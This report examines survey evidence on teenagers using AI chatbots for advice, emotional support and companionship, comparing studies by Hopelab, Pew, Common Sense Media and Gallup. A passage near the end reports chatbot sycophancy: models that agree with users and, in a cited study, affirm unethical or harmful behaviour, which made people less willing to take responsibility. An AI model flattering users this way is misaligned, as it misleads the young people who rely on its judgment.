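The answers about advice mostly concern questions that are hard to ask an adult. One boy wrote that teens use AI "to find answers to questions teens are scared to ask their parents", and another wrote that "we ask questions they won't answer". A girl mentioned "questions about dating and stuff like that". One girl warned parents that AI gives advice on any subject, appropriate or not. Another described teens who hide a problem by using AI's answers in conversation to seem fine and free of stress.

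Some of the answers about companionship describe pretending. A girl wrote that "teens use AI to pretend they have someone to talk to", or to pretend they are talking to a favourite fictional character. Another mentioned "a fake bf or friend". Other teens described something closer to comfort, writing "It listens" or "That robot makes me feel important". One boy said AI helped him feel better about being who he was.

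Respondents mentioned freedom from judgment in answers about both companionship and advice. A nonbinary teen liked being able to ask questions "without feeling any pressure". A girl wrote that teens use AI because they are lonely and "real people are mean and judging sometimes and AI isn't". A boy gave the same explanation and thought parents should check in on their children and not tease them.

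### Why the answers give no percentages

These answers are good evidence that some young people used AI in these ways. The Center for Digital Thriving and its partners say that every theme they report came up repeatedly, and it is hard to see why several teenagers would independently make false claims about confiding in chatbots. But "repeatedly" could mean five answers out of 1,545 or five hundred, so the answers don't show how common these uses were.

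SSRS asked about "teens", so respondents could describe themselves, their friends or something they had seen online. The report's passage on companionship and comfort quotes eleven answers, some only a few words long. Only one, about the robot, uses "I" or "me". The rest use "we", "you", "teens" or "people", or have no subject. Their wording doesn't show whether the writers were describing their own experience, since people often attribute an embarrassing habit to their whole age group.

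Teens were also asked for only one thing, so a teenager who used AI both to cheat and to talk about a break-up had to choose, and may have mentioned whichever seemed more likely to surprise or reassure an adult. Even a full tally would therefore have measured the share of teens who thought companionship was what adults most needed to hear about, which could be much higher or lower than the share who used AI for company.

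The publishers acknowledge most of this in a note, where they describe the answers as the views of "some teens and not all teens" and disclaim "any suggestion of prevalence". The report says AI is a conversation partner "for some teens", but Hopelab's web summary says "many teens" describe it that way, which no count supports. The web summary also mixes these quotations with percentages from the national survey, so a reader could easily assume that the 1,545 teens supplied both.

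### What later surveys measured

Later surveys did ask about these uses directly, with results ranging from 12% to 72%. The lowest figures come from Pew's autumn 2025 survey, in which McClain and colleagues found that 12% of all American teens aged 13 to 17 had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. Among the 64% who used chatbots, the shares were about 19% and 25%.

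Black teens were the most likely to have sought emotional support or advice (21%, compared with 13% of Hispanic teens and 8% of white teens). Higher overall use of chatbots doesn't account for the gap, because among chatbot users alone the shares work out to about 30%, 19% and 14% respectively.

Pew's figures may be somewhat low because teens had a reason not to report getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Pew's partner Ipsos recruited them through their parents, and 58% of the parents were not OK with that use. It was the only one of eight uses that a majority rejected.

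The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which reported that 72% of teens had used an AI companion at least once. An AI companion usually means a chatbot used for conversation, friendship, romance or emotional support, such as the characters on Character.AI or Replika. NORC surveyed 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 for the report from 30 April to 14 May 2025. According to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 341 of them belonged to an opt-in panel.

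The survey defined AI companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that this could include general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. Michael Robb, who wrote the full report with Supreet Mann, told Education Week (2025) that some teens might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots despite the definition, but he thought the number using companions was probably still large.

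Pew's results make that confusion seem likely, because only 64% of teens said in the autumn that they used chatbots of any kind, while 72% had reported using AI companions in the spring. Part of the difference may come from teens who had tried a companion and stopped, since Pew's wording tends to leave them out. Still, much of the 72% probably reflects ordinary use of ChatGPT and similar tools.

The 2025 survey also found that 33% of teens had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, according to Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. This category included emotional support, friendship and romance, but also role-playing and conversation practice, so a teenager who acted out a scene with a cartoon villain or rehearsed a job interview would count.

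Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey asked about a different activity, discussing feelings or personal problems with AI. It reportedly found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had done this. Since 86% of the children surveyed had used AI, that is about 32% of all those surveyed.

Gallup published the largest study in November 2026, with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% of respondents had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. It gives the sample as more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the number as 15,925 and says the survey ran from 28 May to 21 August.

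| Survey | Ages | What counted | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% | All teens |
| The same survey | 13–17 | Used one for social interaction and relationships | 33% | All teens |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% | All teens |
| The same survey | 13–17 | Ever used one for emotional support or advice | 12% | All teens |
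| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% | AI users |
| Gallup, summer 2026 | 15–22 | Asked AI for advice | 68% | Respondents in 16 countries |
| The same survey | 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% | Respondents in 16 countries |

Differences in wording explain much of the range. Gallup's 68% seems to cover advice of every kind, including which phone to buy, while Pew put "advice" next to "emotional support," which directed teens to personal matters. Teens may also discuss a personal problem with a chatbot, such as how to answer a hurtful message, without thinking of it as emotional support.

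The gap between Pew's 12% and Common Sense Media's 33% is smaller than it looks, because the 12% covers only one of two relevant Pew categories. Between 16% and 28% of teens in Pew's survey had used chatbots for support, casual conversation or both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Common Sense Media also counted role-play, romance and conversation practice, which could explain the rest of the gap. So could its use of opt-in respondents, whom Pew did not use. Growth in chatbot use can't explain the gap, because Common Sense Media's survey came first.

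Common Sense Media also reported that about one in three companion users had discussed serious matters with AI instead of with people. They make up about 24% of all teens, a smaller share than the one in three teens who used companions socially.

Gallup's 33% figure covers 16 countries and may not describe Americans, since young people in the United States, Britain and Canada used AI less than those elsewhere. Gault also words the finding both as having an AI companion and as using AI "as a companion". Someone who chatted with ChatGPT once out of boredom fits only the second description.

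Between one in eight and one in three American teens had probably used AI for emotional or social purposes by 2025 or early 2026, depending on which uses are counted. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Rithm Project finding within this range, that 18% of American teens used AI for personal and relational support. We don't know how much these uses have grown since 2023, because the national survey did not measure them.

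### Why some young people confide in chatbots

*Six Reasons* is a memo by Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving that follows up on their 2024 work. In spring 2026 they spoke with 30 people aged 14 to 22, apparently 19 high school students in four focus groups and 11 in individual interviews. They deliberately recruited many LGBTQ+ participants and young people of colour. All 11 interviewees already used AI for emotional support, while the focus groups included people who did not, some of them firmly opposed to it. The conversations therefore give much more detail about motives than the one-line answers of 2023, but they can't show how common each motive is.

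Participants often turned to chatbots because they found it hard to confide in other people. Some did not want to burden friends. One had been discussing relationship problems with a friend, but the friend went through a break-up and no longer wanted to hear about conflict, so the participant used a chatbot instead "out of respect". Others feared that people would judge them or use their secrets against them. Some felt that nobody around them understood. For example, a Black woman asked ChatGPT about microaggressions because she thought her white best friend would not relate to them.

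The remaining three reasons are that chatbots answer immediately, seem neutral in an argument, and give detailed advice. They answer even at four in the morning. One woman asked ChatGPT whether she was "in the wrong", since her friends were likely to take her side. A boy who was nervous before a football match got a list of ways to calm down from a chatbot, while his father just told him to focus on the game.

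In 2024 the publishers emphasised that AI does not judge. Hopelab now adds that young people also want to control who sees their secrets. One participant, who reported severe trust issues, said that "you can just delete a ChatGPT log". This is a useful refinement, though the idea had already appeared in the 2023 answers, where one boy described AI as an outlet for things "you don't want anyone else to know".

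Young people who confide in a chatbot may have less control over their information than they think. Their classmates may never see the conversation, but the company that runs the chatbot receives it, has its own reasons to use the data and could have a data breach. These young people care about who sees their information, as do those who have never used generative AI because of privacy concerns, but they are thinking more of friends and parents than of companies.

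Participants named drawbacks too. The participant who had turned to a chatbot out of respect for a friend became irritated when friends did not reply quickly. A teenage girl said that AI "agrees with whatever you want to hear", and asked why someone who is used to that would talk to a person who might disagree. Another participant found ChatGPT more thorough but thought people were better at "emotional warmth, honesty, and closeness".

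The girl's complaint undermines one of the six reasons, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user is a poor judge of who is in the wrong, even if it seems neutral. Hopelab cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that chatbots were more likely than humans to affirm unethical, harmful or illegal behaviour. They also found that people who consulted flattering models about personal matters became less willing to take responsibility and apologise.

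Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving held these conversations while designing a larger survey. The memo contains no results from it.

### Do chatbots fill a gap or replace people?

Young people may be using AI where human support is missing. Several of the 2023 answers fit this interpretation, such as the boy's comment that AI helps "when people around us can't help". So does the example from the 2026 interviews of a participant who was estranged from their family and went to a chatbot for adult advice. Hopelab also cites research by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, which found that about one in eight young people with mental health struggles had discussed mental health concerns with generative AI. Those who faced barriers to care were the most likely to do so.

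On the other reading, AI takes the place of people who are available. "At this point, I go to ChatGPT first before going to people," one woman told the interviewers. A young man preferred chatbots to therapy. According to Hopelab, the Rithm Project found that nearly half of the teens who used chatbots for emotional support did so more often than they turned to people in their lives. That result is ambiguous because a teenager with few people to turn to would give the same answer as one who had stopped calling friends.

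The Gallup study makes a simple version of the first reading unlikely. About 93% of respondents had a close friend they saw in person. Even if the other 7% all used AI as a companion, about four-fifths of the 33% who did would still have such a friend. But a friend may be asleep, busy or the person the problem is about. Many of the reasons given in Hopelab's interviews came from people who had friends but felt unable to ask them for help at that moment.

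A single episode can support both readings. The participant whose friend had just gone through a break-up lacked support at the time and was being considerate. But Hopelab points to research suggesting that friendships grow stronger when people talk through problems together, even sad ones, so the two may also have missed a chance to strengthen their friendship. Some participants also used chatbots to help them reach out to people, for example to word an email to a grieving friend.

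In the Gallup study, people who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness, and Hopelab cites a similar pattern in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey. Both surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't show what explains the association. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as having no adult to trust, may lead to both. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell which of these explains it.

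The association could appear even if chatbots made teenagers less lonely. Suppose lonely teenagers score 8 on a ten-point loneliness scale and fall to 7 after they start talking to a chatbot, while other teenagers score 4 and never use one. A survey taken afterwards would still show that chatbot users were much lonelier than other teenagers. To detect the improvement, researchers would need to measure the same people before and after they started using a chatbot, and compare them with similar people who did not use one.

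Experiments can make that comparison. Antipov describes one at the University of British Columbia in which talking with peers reduced students' loneliness by about 9%, and talking with a chatbot reduced it by about 2%. If the effects are similar elsewhere, a chatbot would slightly help a student who would otherwise spend the evening alone, but would be a poor substitute if the student could have talked to a friend. The percentages don't show which situation is more common, or whether students who get used to chatbots see their friends less.
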